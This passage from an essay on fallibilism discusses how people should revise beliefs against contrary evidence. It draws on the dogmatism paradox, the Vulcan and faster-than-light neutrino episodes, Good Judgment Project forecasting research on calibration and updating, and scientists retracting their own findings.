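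Richard Jeffrey replied differently to Rudner in 1956, arguing that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. The woman with the well can make that decision herself. If safe water is worth 1 to her and illness is worth -5, drinking is better than walking when her credence that the water is safe is above 5/6, by the same arithmetic that gave Pettigrew's threshold. She should therefore drink when her credence is 0.90, but not after an adverse test has lowered it to 0.69. If illness might kill her, she should require a much higher credence before drinking, but the danger is not evidence that the water is bad.

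Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report that a probability is 0.90, a scientist must accept that figure, and she might be wrong about that too. She must also decide when to stop collecting data and which readings to discard. The stakes can properly affect these decisions, but they seem to bear on how hard a person should look and what she should do, rather than on what her present evidence supports. The shipowner should have ordered an inspection even if the evidence made it 95 per cent probable that his ship was sound.

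Clifford doubted that belief and action can be fully separated. He granted that a man who is sure his ship is sound could still have it examined, but thought that nobody who already holds a strong belief can investigate it as fairly as someone in doubt. A person with a lot at stake therefore has some reason to delay making up her mind, as well as to delay acting.

### What counts against a belief

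People forget where they got many of their beliefs. Hookway attributes to both James and Levi the view that a person needs no reason to keep a belief until she has some positive reason to doubt it. In *Degrees of Belief*, Levi (2005) extends this view to the rules people use to judge how probable their evidence makes a claim, which they may keep by default, but not under all circumstances.

Dropping a belief leaves a person with fewer answers, but it cannot add an error the way adopting one can. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) explains that, for this reason, Levi thinks both truth and information matter when people add beliefs, but only information matters when they remove them.

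This default saves much pointless checking, but it is easy to abuse. The shipowner was only keeping an old belief, but he was at fault because he had specific reasons to doubt it. Philosophers call such reasons defeaters. John Pollock distinguished two kinds, and the traveller who read in a printed timetable that the last train leaves at 22:40 could meet either.

A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the belief is false. If she sees a notice at the station giving the time as 22:15, she has a reason to think the train does not leave at 22:40.

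An *undercutting* defeater removes the support for a belief without supporting its denial. If she notices that her timetable is two years old, she loses much of her reason to expect a train at 22:40, but she has no reason to expect one at 22:15 instead.

After reading the notice, she should plan for 22:15, but after noticing the date on the timetable, she should find out the time. New evidence can also remove a defeater. If she reads the notice again and sees that it applies only on Sundays, her original reason is as good as before.

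### The dogmatism paradox

In a lecture in 1972, Saul Kripke presented an argument that someone who knows something may ignore all evidence against it. Gilbert Harman published a version the next year. Suppose that the last train does leave at 22:40 and the traveller knows it from a current timetable. The argument then goes as follows:

1. She knows that the last train leaves at 22:40.
2. If it does, any evidence that it leaves at another time is misleading, because it supports something false.
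3. She can work this out, so she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. A person may ignore evidence that she knows to be misleading.
5. So she may ignore any evidence that the train leaves at another time.

The conclusion is absurd, since it would allow people to close their minds as soon as they knew anything. Yet each step looks reasonable.

Harman replied that knowledge can be lost. Before the traveller meets any contrary evidence, she knows that such evidence would be misleading. But if a station guard then tells her that the train leaves at 22:15, she may no longer know that it leaves at 22:40, even if the guard is mistaken. If she no longer knows this, she can't use it as a reason to dismiss what he says.

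This handles strong evidence well, but it doesn't address Kripke's version of the puzzle, which is about what she should resolve to do now, while she still knows. If all contrary evidence is misleading and might cause her to lose a true belief, it seems that she should decide in advance not to talk to guards. It also doesn't address evidence too weak to destroy her knowledge. Assaf Sharon and Levi Spectre argued in 2010 that replies like Harman's deal with only part of the puzzle, and that the whole puzzle gives us a reason to doubt closure, the principle about deduction that Brown also rejects.

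Weak evidence against a belief should lower a person's confidence even when it is not enough to change her mind, because otherwise it can never add up. Suppose the traveller's credence that her train leaves at 22:40 is 0.99, so her odds are 99 to 1. A stranger says it leaves earlier, and she thinks a stranger would be ten times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false. Her odds should fall to 9.9 to 1, a credence of about 0.91, so she can still think he is probably mistaken. If a second stranger independently says the same, her odds should fall to 99 to 100, and she should no longer believe the train leaves at 22:40. But if she had dismissed the first stranger because she knew better, her credence would still be 0.99 when she met the second, and she could dismiss him, and anyone after him, on the same ground.

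A fallibilist can therefore reject step 4. Even if the traveller knows that the first stranger is wrong, what he says should lower her credence, because her grounds for disagreeing with him don't guarantee that she is right. She also has a reason to ask the guard, since she loses nothing by asking and, with a credence of 0.99, there is a small chance that it will save her from missing the last train. Infallibilists who give everything a person knows a probability of 1 have to explain why a sensible person would ask, because on their view she has nothing to gain from asking while she still knows.

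### What a failed prediction refutes

In science, contrary evidence usually conflicts with several beliefs at once. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that nobody can test a physical theory in isolation. To derive a prediction, a physicist also assumes, among other things, that her instruments work and that nothing is disturbing the experiment. If the prediction fails, she learns that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but she cannot deduce which. W. V. Quine took this further in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any statement whatever happens, if they make large enough changes to their other beliefs.

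People sometimes conclude that scientists may blame whatever they like. But assumptions that logic treats alike can differ greatly in how well evidence supports them. Suppose that an astronomer has credence 0.9 in a theory of gravity and, independently, credence 0.6 that no unseen planet is disturbing the orbit she is studying. Together, they imply a position for the planet, and it turns up somewhere else. This rules out the possibility that both assumptions are true, to which she gave 0.54. The remaining possibilities are:

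| | Credence before |
|---|---|
| Theory true, unseen planet | 0.36 |
| Theory false, no unseen planet | 0.06 |
| Theory false, unseen planet | 0.04 |

Suppose an astronomer's prediction relies on a theory and on the assumption that no unseen planet exists. Her credence is 0.90 in the theory and 0.60 in the assumption, and she treats the two as independent. If the prediction fails, then the theory is false, the assumption is false, or both are. If the failure was equally likely in each of these cases, their relative probabilities stay the same. Her credence in the theory then falls only to 0.78, while her credence in the assumption falls to 0.13. She should therefore mostly blame the assumption, which she trusted less, and look for an unseen planet.

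Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, defended this kind of loyalty in 1962. Every major theory conflicts with some observations, and scientists who stopped to question their theory at each conflict would get little done. For about sixty years after Newton, calculations from his theory gave only half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit slowly turns. A few people suggested changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply it. Kuhn also thought that by persisting with a theory, scientists do the detailed work that eventually shows where it really fails.

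Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had learned much from Popper, tried to specify when it is reasonable to keep a theory despite contrary evidence. He described scientists as working in research programmes, each with a "hard core" of laws that they agree not to question and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust to fit the evidence. A programme is progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if scientists only adjust it after each failure to accommodate the result.

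### Uranus and Mercury

Astronomers faced nearly the same problem twice in the nineteenth century, and both times Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet as the solution. He first calculated where a planet disturbing Uranus would have to be, and John Couch Adams made similar calculations in England. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed the Berlin telescope where Le Verrier had told him to look and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place.

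In 1859 Le Verrier reported a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit too. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, and it was moving slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Later measurements put the difference at about 43 seconds of arc a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier suggested that one or more small bodies were circling inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault then reported that he had seen a dark spot cross the sun. Le Verrier visited him, believed him, and announced a new planet, which became known as Vulcan.

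This was a sensible guess, given what had happened with Uranus. If Vulcan existed, it should have repeatedly passed in front of the sun and been visible near it during eclipses. Some observers thought they saw it, but nobody could confirm their sightings. Astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California photographed the sky around the sun during the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908, and did not find the planet.

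In the example above, suppose the astronomer makes a search that would find an unseen planet nine times in ten if one existed, and it finds nothing. The two credences that include an unseen planet shrink from 0.36 and 0.04 to 0.036 and 0.004, while the 0.06 for "theory false, no unseen planet" stays the same. An unseen planet is now a less likely explanation of the first failure, so the astronomer's credence in the theory of gravity falls from 0.78 to 0.36 (0.036 out of 0.100).

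The real astronomers trusted Newton's theory far more than this, with good reason, and they had other possible explanations for the discrepancy. Hugo von Seeliger blamed a cloud of dust near the sun. Asaph Hall proposed in 1894 to change the law of gravity slightly, just enough to fit Mercury's orbit. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the missing 43 seconds without being adjusted to fit them.

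Astronomers had good reason to keep using Newton's theory until 1915, because they had nothing better and it still predicted the motions of every planet but Mercury very accurately. This wasn't dogmatic, since someone can use a theory while suspecting that it is not exactly true. The hypothesis that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit deserved less patience, because thorough searches that should have found the planet kept failing.

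### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, physicists distrusted an observation rather than the theory it contradicted. OPERA, an experiment in Italy, had timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, over the 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. According to relativity, nothing that starts out slower than light can overtake it. The team had recorded about 16,000 neutrinos, and luck alone would produce such a result less than once in a hundred million tries.

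Most physicists still expected to hear of a mistake. Their doubt was reasonable rather than dogmatic, because the figure of one in a hundred million covers only chance, not faulty equipment. Suppose a physicist thought an experiment this complicated had a one in a thousand chance of containing a hidden fault that would produce the early arrival. The result would then be at most about a thousand times as likely if neutrinos outran light as if they didn't. If her odds against neutrinos outrunning light had been a million to one, they should still be at least about a thousand to one.

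She also had independent evidence. In 1987 astronomers detected neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away a few hours before its light arrived, as expected if neutrinos escape from the star first. At the speed OPERA had measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light. This wasn't decisive, because those neutrinos had much lower energies than OPERA's.

The OPERA team had looked for errors for months, and published the result to ask others for help in the search. In November they repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same answer, which ruled out one mistake but not a fault in the clocks. Early in 2012 they found two faults. A badly connected optical cable had made the neutrinos seem to arrive too early, and a clock running slightly fast had had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. These discoveries were undercutting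 defeaters, since they removed the reason to think that neutrinos travelled faster than light without showing that they didn't. A rebutting defeater followed in March, when the team running ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, timed neutrinos from CERN and found that they travelled at about the speed of light, and OPERA's corrected measurements agreed.

### Patience and dogmatism

The physicists who doubted OPERA's result and the shipowner who dismissed the rumours about his ship both kept an old belief despite contrary evidence. The physicists' doubts led them to inspect the cables. The shipowner used his doubts to avoid having the hull examined, though paying for an examination could have shown him whether he was right. A patient person treats "something else must be wrong" as a claim to investigate, and she becomes less confident in her old belief if she looks where the fault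 should be and doesn't find it.

The history of Vulcan shows that making testable claims is not enough. Le Verrier made them to the end of his life, but he seems to have given each failure very little weight. Astronomers watched for a crossing of the Sun that he had predicted for March 1877 and saw nothing, and he died that September still believing in the planet.

Nobody has found a rule for how many failures should make someone give up an idea. Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standards for judging research programmes were empty without a time limit, since a degenerating programme may always recover. Lakatos accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with one, provided that she admits how badly it has done. He added that journals may reject her papers and foundations may refuse to fund her. This division of labour is reasonable because a community can let a few members pursue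 an unlikely idea if the rest work on other things. A single person has to be more careful when the decision is hers alone, such as whether a ship should sail, because she can't leave it to others to hold the opposite view.

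## What forecasting records show about calibration and updating

If a shipowner says his ship has a 95 per cent chance of arriving safely and it sinks, nobody can tell from that one voyage whether he judged the evidence badly. But if he says the same about each of a thousand ships, about fifty should sink. He was overconfident if three hundred sink and too cautious if none do.

A person is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the claims she gives an 80 per cent probability turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability she uses. When she gives probabilities instead of saying only "I may be wrong", other people can check them against her record. Being wrong less than about one time in five on her 80 per cent claims is also a fault, because people who rely on her will take precautions they don't need. The author who gave each of her 300 historical claims a 99 per cent chance of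 being true would be perfectly calibrated if three of them were false.

Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Suppose each of a person's forecasts has an 80 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. In ten forecasts, she has only a 30 per cent chance of being right exactly eight times, and a 12 per cent chance of being right six times or fewer. In a hundred, she will almost always be right between 70 and 90 times.

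Even a long record doesn't show whether a single forecast gave the correct probability. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, give the example of Nate Silver, who put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election at about 70 per cent the day before the vote. She lost, but we can't know whether 70 per cent was right.

### Ten forecasts of rain

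Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, use a standard division of the Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability.

To calculate them, group the forecasts by the probability stated. Suppose that *n*ₖ of a person's *N* forecasts give the probability *f*ₖ. Let *o*ₖ be the share of those events that happened, and *o* the share of all the events that happened. Then

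Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

Calibration error measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and is zero if they match. Resolution measures how well her forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't, so higher is better. Variability depends only on the events and is greatest when half of them happen. For example, rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because the weather in Philadelphia varies more.

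Suppose that four people forecast rain for the same ten days and it rains on five of them. They all agree that five days look wet and five look dry. It rains on four of the wet-looking days and one of the dry-looking days. Variability is 0.25 for everyone, but their scores differ because they state different probabilities:

| Chance of rain stated for wet-looking and dry-looking days | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
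|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Suppose another forecaster says 80 per cent on half the days and 20 per cent on the rest, and it rains at those rates. He is just as well calibrated and much more useful. Changing his forecasts to 60 and 40 per cent would make them too cautious, while changing them to 100 and 0 per cent would make them too confident. Either change would worsen his Brier score, which is based on squared error, by the same amount.

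Good forecasting therefore takes more than admitting that one may be wrong. The person who always says 50 per cent admits this as fully as anyone can, but she has the worst score of the four.

### Why honest forecasts have the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster has credence *p* that it will rain but states the probability *f*. Her expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

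Her forecast *f* affects only the last term, which is zero when *f* equals *p* and positive otherwise. If her credence is 0.8, she expects a squared error of 0.16 if she states 0.8, and 0.20 if she states either 0.6 or 1. Squared error is therefore strictly proper, and it gives her no reason to express more or less confidence than she has.

Among other proper scores, the logarithmic score penalizes confident errors more than the Brier score does, and the spherical score penalizes them less. Mellers and her colleagues found that their main results held under all three.

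A proper score encourages honest forecasts only from people who want the best expected score. Someone who wants to come first among hundreds of forecasters may do better to exaggerate, because if her bold forecasts happen to come true, she will beat everyone who was sensibly cautious. The tournaments that Mellers and her colleagues studied paid people the same regardless of accuracy, but the organisers published the leaders' names or scores, so some forecasters may have wanted to come first.

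### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament between five university-based teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. They recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the chances of political and economic events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

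Volunteers could change a forecast at any time until the question closed. The researchers scored the forecast each person had in place each day, so neglecting an outdated forecast continued to hurt a person's score. They added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score compared with counting only one. All the tournament scores below use this scale, where 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always saying 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions gives 0.5.

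The researchers randomly assigned people to different conditions to test what improves forecasts. Some people took about 45 minutes of probability training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others discussed the questions in teams. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. In the last week of questions that stayed open for at least a month, untrained people working alone in the first year averaged a score of 0.31, while trained teams averaged 0.19 (lower scores are better). Someone who always gave the outcome that happened a probability of 61 per cent would score about 0.31, and someone who always gave it 69 per cent would score about 0.19.

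Training had a modest but lasting benefit. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved forecasting scores by 6 to 11 per cent in tournaments over four years.

After the first year, the researchers put the best 2 per cent of forecasters into teams of their own and called them superforecasters. In the last week of questions in the second year, these teams had an average score of 0.07, against 0.16 for ordinary teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years running. They should have fallen back towards the average if their first-year success had been mostly luck. They also made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6.

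The superforecasters' success is weaker evidence about teamwork than the results of the random assignments. The researchers chose superforecasters for their ability and then gave them exceptional teammates, but did not leave a random half of them in ordinary teams for comparison, so it is unclear how much they gained from working together or from revising their forecasts so often.

### When confident forecasts went wrong

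Overall, the volunteers were well calibrated, though somewhat overconfident. They did worst when they said 100 per cent. Only about 70 per cent of these forecasts were right when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, compared with about 90 per cent in the last fifth.

Mellers and her colleagues attributed the overconfidence to a lack of updating. That can explain why bad forecasts stayed in place, but a forecaster who says 100 per cent when she has a 70 per cent chance of being right is overconfident from the start. If she revised her forecast later, the mistake would count against her on fewer days, but to avoid it altogether she would have to start with a lower probability.

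Good forecasters can also do badly on a single question. In September 2011, the researchers asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, roughly how often such clashes had happened in similar periods, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

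They still had good reason to lower their estimates. Suppose someone starts at 20 per cent with four months to go and thinks a clash is equally likely at any time. The chance of a clash in the first month is about 5.4 per cent, and a clash would raise her credence to 100 per cent. If there is no clash, her credence should fall to about 15.4 per cent. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 20 per cent, as conservation of expected evidence requires. She can expect her credence to fall most of the time because the small chance of a much larger rise balances the likely fall.

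### People who revise often

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) looked for traits and habits linked to accuracy among 743 people who had made forecasts for two years. Of the habits they measured, how often people updated their forecasts had the strongest link to accuracy. People who made more forecasts per question tended to have lower scores, which are better on this scale. The correlation was −0.49, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation.

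They also asked people how strongly they agreed with statements about keeping an open mind. The correlation between these answers and scores was only −0.10. People can believe in reconsidering their opinions and still forget to revisit their forecasts.

Mellers and colleagues found that people who updated often were no more accurate than others in their first forecasts on each question, but their advantage was larger in their last forecasts than across all their forecasts. This fits the idea that people became more accurate by revising. But the researchers did not assign anyone to revise more often, and people who revised more may also have followed the news more closely or enjoyed the work more. The correlation therefore does not show how much anyone would gain by revising more often without learning anything new.

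### Small steps

Atanasov and his co-workers asked whether accurate forecasters also change their forecasts by smaller amounts. If someone entered 25 per cent, entered 25 per cent again, then moved to 45 per cent and finally to 9 per cent, the researchers would count three different forecasts and one confirmation, with an average change of 28 percentage points.

Researchers studied 515 people who had each forecast alone on some of 481 questions between 2011 and 2015. They measured how each person updated on a random half of their questions and how accurate they were on the other half, so that habits and accuracy were not judged on the same events. They repeated this with different random splits. The average person made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time. People who made smaller and more frequent changes were usually more accurate. Those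 who often re-entered the same forecast were slightly less accurate.

When the researchers divided people at the middle of the group for both size and frequency of changes, they got these results:

| Changes | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
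| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

All four groups faced equally difficult questions. People who made small, frequent changes did best mainly because they had better resolution. Their calibration was nearly perfect, but the other groups also had little calibration error, so calibration explains little of the difference.

People who made smaller changes were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Their results therefore don't show that people should deliberately make smaller changes. The researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been larger or smaller. Making every change 30 per cent smaller would have worsened scores by up to 4 per cent, while making them 20 to 30 per cent larger would have improved scores by only 0.3 per cent. About two thirds of people would have done better with larger changes.

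The link between small updates and accuracy may also depend on the questions. In 73 per cent of them, time mattered and the status quo held, so forecasters did well by gradually lowering the probability of change. On the remaining questions, people who made smaller updates did only slightly better, and the difference could have been due to chance. Only 165 people had answered enough of these questions for the comparison, so a real link could have been hard to detect. Atanasov's team warn that the result might not hold in areas such as sport or drug trials, where a single event can justify a large update.

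### What training changed

The researchers assigned training at random, so they could also test how it affected updating. Trained people made smaller changes, by 12 per cent on average. They also made about 15 per cent more forecasts per question, though this difference was harder to distinguish from chance.

Atanasov's team estimated that making smaller changes to forecasts accounted for 29 per cent of the benefit of training. This estimate is less secure than the finding that training helped, because the team randomised who received training but not how much people changed their forecasts. Training could have separately improved accuracy and led to smaller changes. For example, someone who learns to start from how often similar events have happened will make a better first forecast. She will then be more accurate and have less reason to make a large change later, even if making small changes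 does not itself improve her accuracy.

### A test for changing one's mind too much or too little

Calibration doesn't show whether a person revised sensibly before her final forecast. Suppose a woman starts out 50 per cent confident that her well is safe and tests it repeatedly with a kit that is right 80 per cent of the time. After each test she forgets the earlier results, so she always puts the chance that the well is safe at either 80 or 20 per cent. She will be perfectly calibrated, because the latest test is right 80 per cent of the time. But she will change her mind after about a third of the tests and never become more certain.

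Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that can detect this kind of mistake. They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's credence and adding up the squares. They measure her uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her current credence, so uncertainty is highest when *p* is one half and zero when she is certain. For a Bayesian, the expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty.

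The proof takes one line of algebra. If her credence changes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

By conservation of expected evidence, a Bayesian's later credence *q* equals their current credence *p* on average. Their movement in belief, (*q* − *p*)², therefore equals the fall in their uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*), on average. When a person's credence tends to drift back towards one half, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average.

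The woman who started at 0.90 in the earlier example gives a check. Her expected movement, counting a favourable result first and an adverse one second, is

0.74 × (0.973 − 0.90)² + 0.26 × (0.692 − 0.90)² ≈ 0.015.

Her uncertainty starts at 0.090 and averages 0.075 after the test, a fall of about 0.015, which equals her expected movement. The two are equal only on average, since an adverse result would make her more uncertain. If she had trusted the kit completely and moved to 1 or 0, her expected movement would have been about 0.218, although her uncertainty could fall by only 0.090.

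If a Bayesian will eventually learn the answer to a question, the squared changes in her probability should add up, on average, to her starting uncertainty, which is 0.25 if she starts at 50 per cent. Her total may be higher by chance, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that it has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 2.69. Thirty moves between 50 and 80 per cent would bring it to 2.7.

They could not set a similar minimum for a single series of forecasts. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a serious blunder, and has an even chance of getting through a long campaign without one. If he makes none, an observer's credence that he will win rises from one half to 1 in tiny daily steps. Her total movement will be close to zero, yet she has updated correctly. Researchers need many series of forecasts to show that someone moves too little.

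Passing the test also doesn't show that a person has used her evidence well. Suppose that 90 per cent of wells are safe, and the woman never tests the well and keeps her forecast at 0.90 until someone tells her the truth. Her expected movement is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals her starting uncertainty. So she passes even though she ignored evidence that would have improved her forecast.

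### Too much movement in real forecasts

In a 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people in the Good Judgment Project who made forecasts about 291 events. On average, people's credences moved 20 per cent more than their uncertainty fell. Some people seem to do this consistently. Among those who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71.

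Careless entries could also produce excess movement, for example if people rounded their credences differently each time. But Augenblick and Rabin calculated that random errors would typically have to be about 13 percentage points for credences near one half to explain the whole result, which they thought was implausibly large.

Overconfidence at the start can cause too much movement even if people don't overreact to news. Suppose a forecaster says 95 per cent when she should say 80 per cent, then moves to 0 or 100 per cent when she learns the answer. Her expected movement is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² ≈ 0.18, almost four times her starting uncertainty of 0.0475. The volunteers were somewhat overconfident, which probably accounts for part of their excess movement.

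Atanasov's team also found excess movement, mostly among people who made large changes, but their recalculations suggested that most people should have changed their final forecasts slightly more. Initial overconfidence may help to explain these seemingly conflicting results. A person who starts out overconfident may have to move a long way when she learns the answer, even if she responded too little to the news in between.

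In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If this is right, telling everyone to revise more, or less, would correct one mistake and worsen the other. A forecaster would do better to ask how much more likely the news would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not.

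Augenblick and Rabin also tested a program on the website Fangraphs that estimates each team's chance of winning during a baseball game. Over 11,753 games, its estimates moved about 7 per cent too little. The program apparently looks up how often teams won from similar positions in the past. Its estimates could go wrong if baseball had changed since those games, or if the program used a detail at one point in the game and ignored it later. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closer to passing the test, moving 4.6 per cent too much, or 1.2 per cent once the researchers removed very small bets.

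Passing the test is a sensible aim for someone whose list of possibilities includes the truth. The woman with an expired kit never considered that it might be useless, so she would not necessarily do best by following Bayes's rule. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows theoretically that when a person's model of the world is wrong, some other ways of updating can outperform the Bayesian one. Departing from Bayes's rule is therefore not always a mistake, though this result doesn't show that the volunteers gained anything from their excess movement.

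### Who took part and what they forecast

The tournament volunteers were an unusual group. To enter, they had to have a degree and complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. In the first two years, 83 per cent were men and almost two thirds had some postgraduate education. Many analyses also left out people who made few forecasts. Random assignment shows that training helped people like these, but it might help less among people who would never volunteer.

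The forecasters also had better conditions for learning than most people do. They answered precise questions, learned the outcomes and saw their scores. In ordinary life, a person may say that something "could well happen" and never find out how often she is right. Mellers and colleagues noted in 2015 that intelligence analysts often make vague forecasts that are hard to score, and so often get no feedback.

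Questions stayed open for about three and a half months on average, and none from the first two years stayed open for much more than a year. Forecasting further ahead may be much harder. In an earlier study, Tetlock asked experts about events up to five years away, and they often struggled to do better than simple statistical rules or even chance.

Every question also needed an answer that the organisers could check by a set date. Nobody can score a credence that all ravens are black in this way, because if they are all black, nobody will be able to confirm it by any set date. Some scientific questions do meet this condition, such as whether a second laboratory will get the same result as the first.

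## How scientists revise their findings

Fallibilists often point to science as evidence that people can be wrong and still make progress. Norton's *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* describes how, at each stage of a science, researchers accept many results that their evidence strongly supports. Some are false, but nobody can yet tell which. New observations expose some of the errors, and scientists replace them with better-supported claims, which later scientists correct in turn. A science could avoid this only if every inference beyond the evidence happened to be right, which Norton calls a fantasy.

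Science can progress without each generation discarding everything the last one believed. Norton describes several discoveries that outlasted the mistaken theories behind them.

### Carnot's engine

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work a heat engine, such as a steam engine, could get from a given amount of heat. He accepted the caloric theory, according to which heat is a substance, caloric, that can't be created or destroyed. On this view an engine works like a water wheel. Caloric drives the machine as it flows from a hot furnace to a cold condenser, and none of it is used up.

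Carnot concluded that the best possible engine is reversible: it could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. He also concluded that the work it gets from each unit of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on whether the engine uses steam or another substance.

Suppose a reversible engine gets 40 units of work from 100 units of heat, and an inventor claims to have a better engine that gets 50. He could use 40 of those to run the reversible engine backwards. On the caloric theory, this would return all 100 units of heat to the furnace and leave 10 units of work that came from nothing. Carnot took that to be impossible, so the better engine cannot exist.

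By about 1850 physicists had accepted that engines turn heat into work. An engine that takes in 100 units of heat and does 40 units of work passes only 60 to the condenser, where Carnot would have said 100. This also undermines his argument, which relied on the 10 extra units of work coming from nothing. The inventor's engine would pass 50 units of heat to the cold body and the reversed engine would take 60 from it, so the extra work would come from cooling the cold body. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) needed a new principle to rule this out. In Thomson's version, no engine can keep doing work just by cooling the coldest thing around it. This principle is now called the second law of thermodynamics, and Carnot's conclusion follows from it.

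Physicists kept Carnot's limit on the efficiency of engines but dropped his original proof and his belief in caloric, an indestructible fluid that was supposed to be heat. Norton thinks this mistaken belief even helped Carnot. Someone who knew that heat turns into work might have assumed that an ideal engine would convert all its heat, and left out the cold body that every heat engine needs. Carnot had to include it, because his theory needed somewhere colder for the caloric to flow.

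Edwin Hubble had similar luck in 1929, when he reported that galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distance. His figure for the rate was about seven times too high, because he had confused two types of star when estimating distances. Astronomers later corrected all the distances by roughly the same factor, so the rate fell but speed was still proportional to distance.

These cases show that people can learn something lasting from a partly false theory, which the pessimistic induction can make hard to believe, but not how often this happens. Norton chose celebrated discoveries, and scientists celebrate a discovery because part of it lasted. Other people may have reasoned just as carefully from the caloric theory and left nothing anyone uses. To learn how well scientists correct their mistakes, we also need to study ordinary results and the people who publish them.

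### Losing confidence in one's own results

In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses", expansive postures that she and her colleagues had said make people bolder. Her statement led Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues to invite other psychologists to make similar statements, as they describe in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021). They accepted statements only from researchers who had lost confidence in a main finding because of their own mistakes, not solely because other laboratories had failed to repeat it.

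The Loss-of-Confidence Project received 13 statements from researchers who no longer trusted one of their own published findings. Julia Strand had reported that people need less effort to follow speech in a noisy room if they watch a circle that changes with the loudness of the voice. She later found that a programming error had delayed the timer whenever the circle was absent, which had produced the whole effect. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann had reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more likely to be managers. Uri Simonsohn reanalysed an expanded version of their data, controlling better for how common each name was, and the difference disappeared. The three then published the new result together.

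Seven of the statements described *p*-hacking, in which a researcher tries several analyses and reports one that supports her hypothesis, without accounting for how many she tried. Christopher Chabris had tested whether chess masters recognise positions faster with the right half of the brain. He and his co-author tried different rules for discarding unusual measurements and chose an uncommon one that gave the result they expected.

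Researchers can *p*-hack without intending to mislead. Richard Lucas, for example, left out some participants who seemed to have misunderstood his instructions. He still finds that reason convincing, but admits he would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as he wanted.

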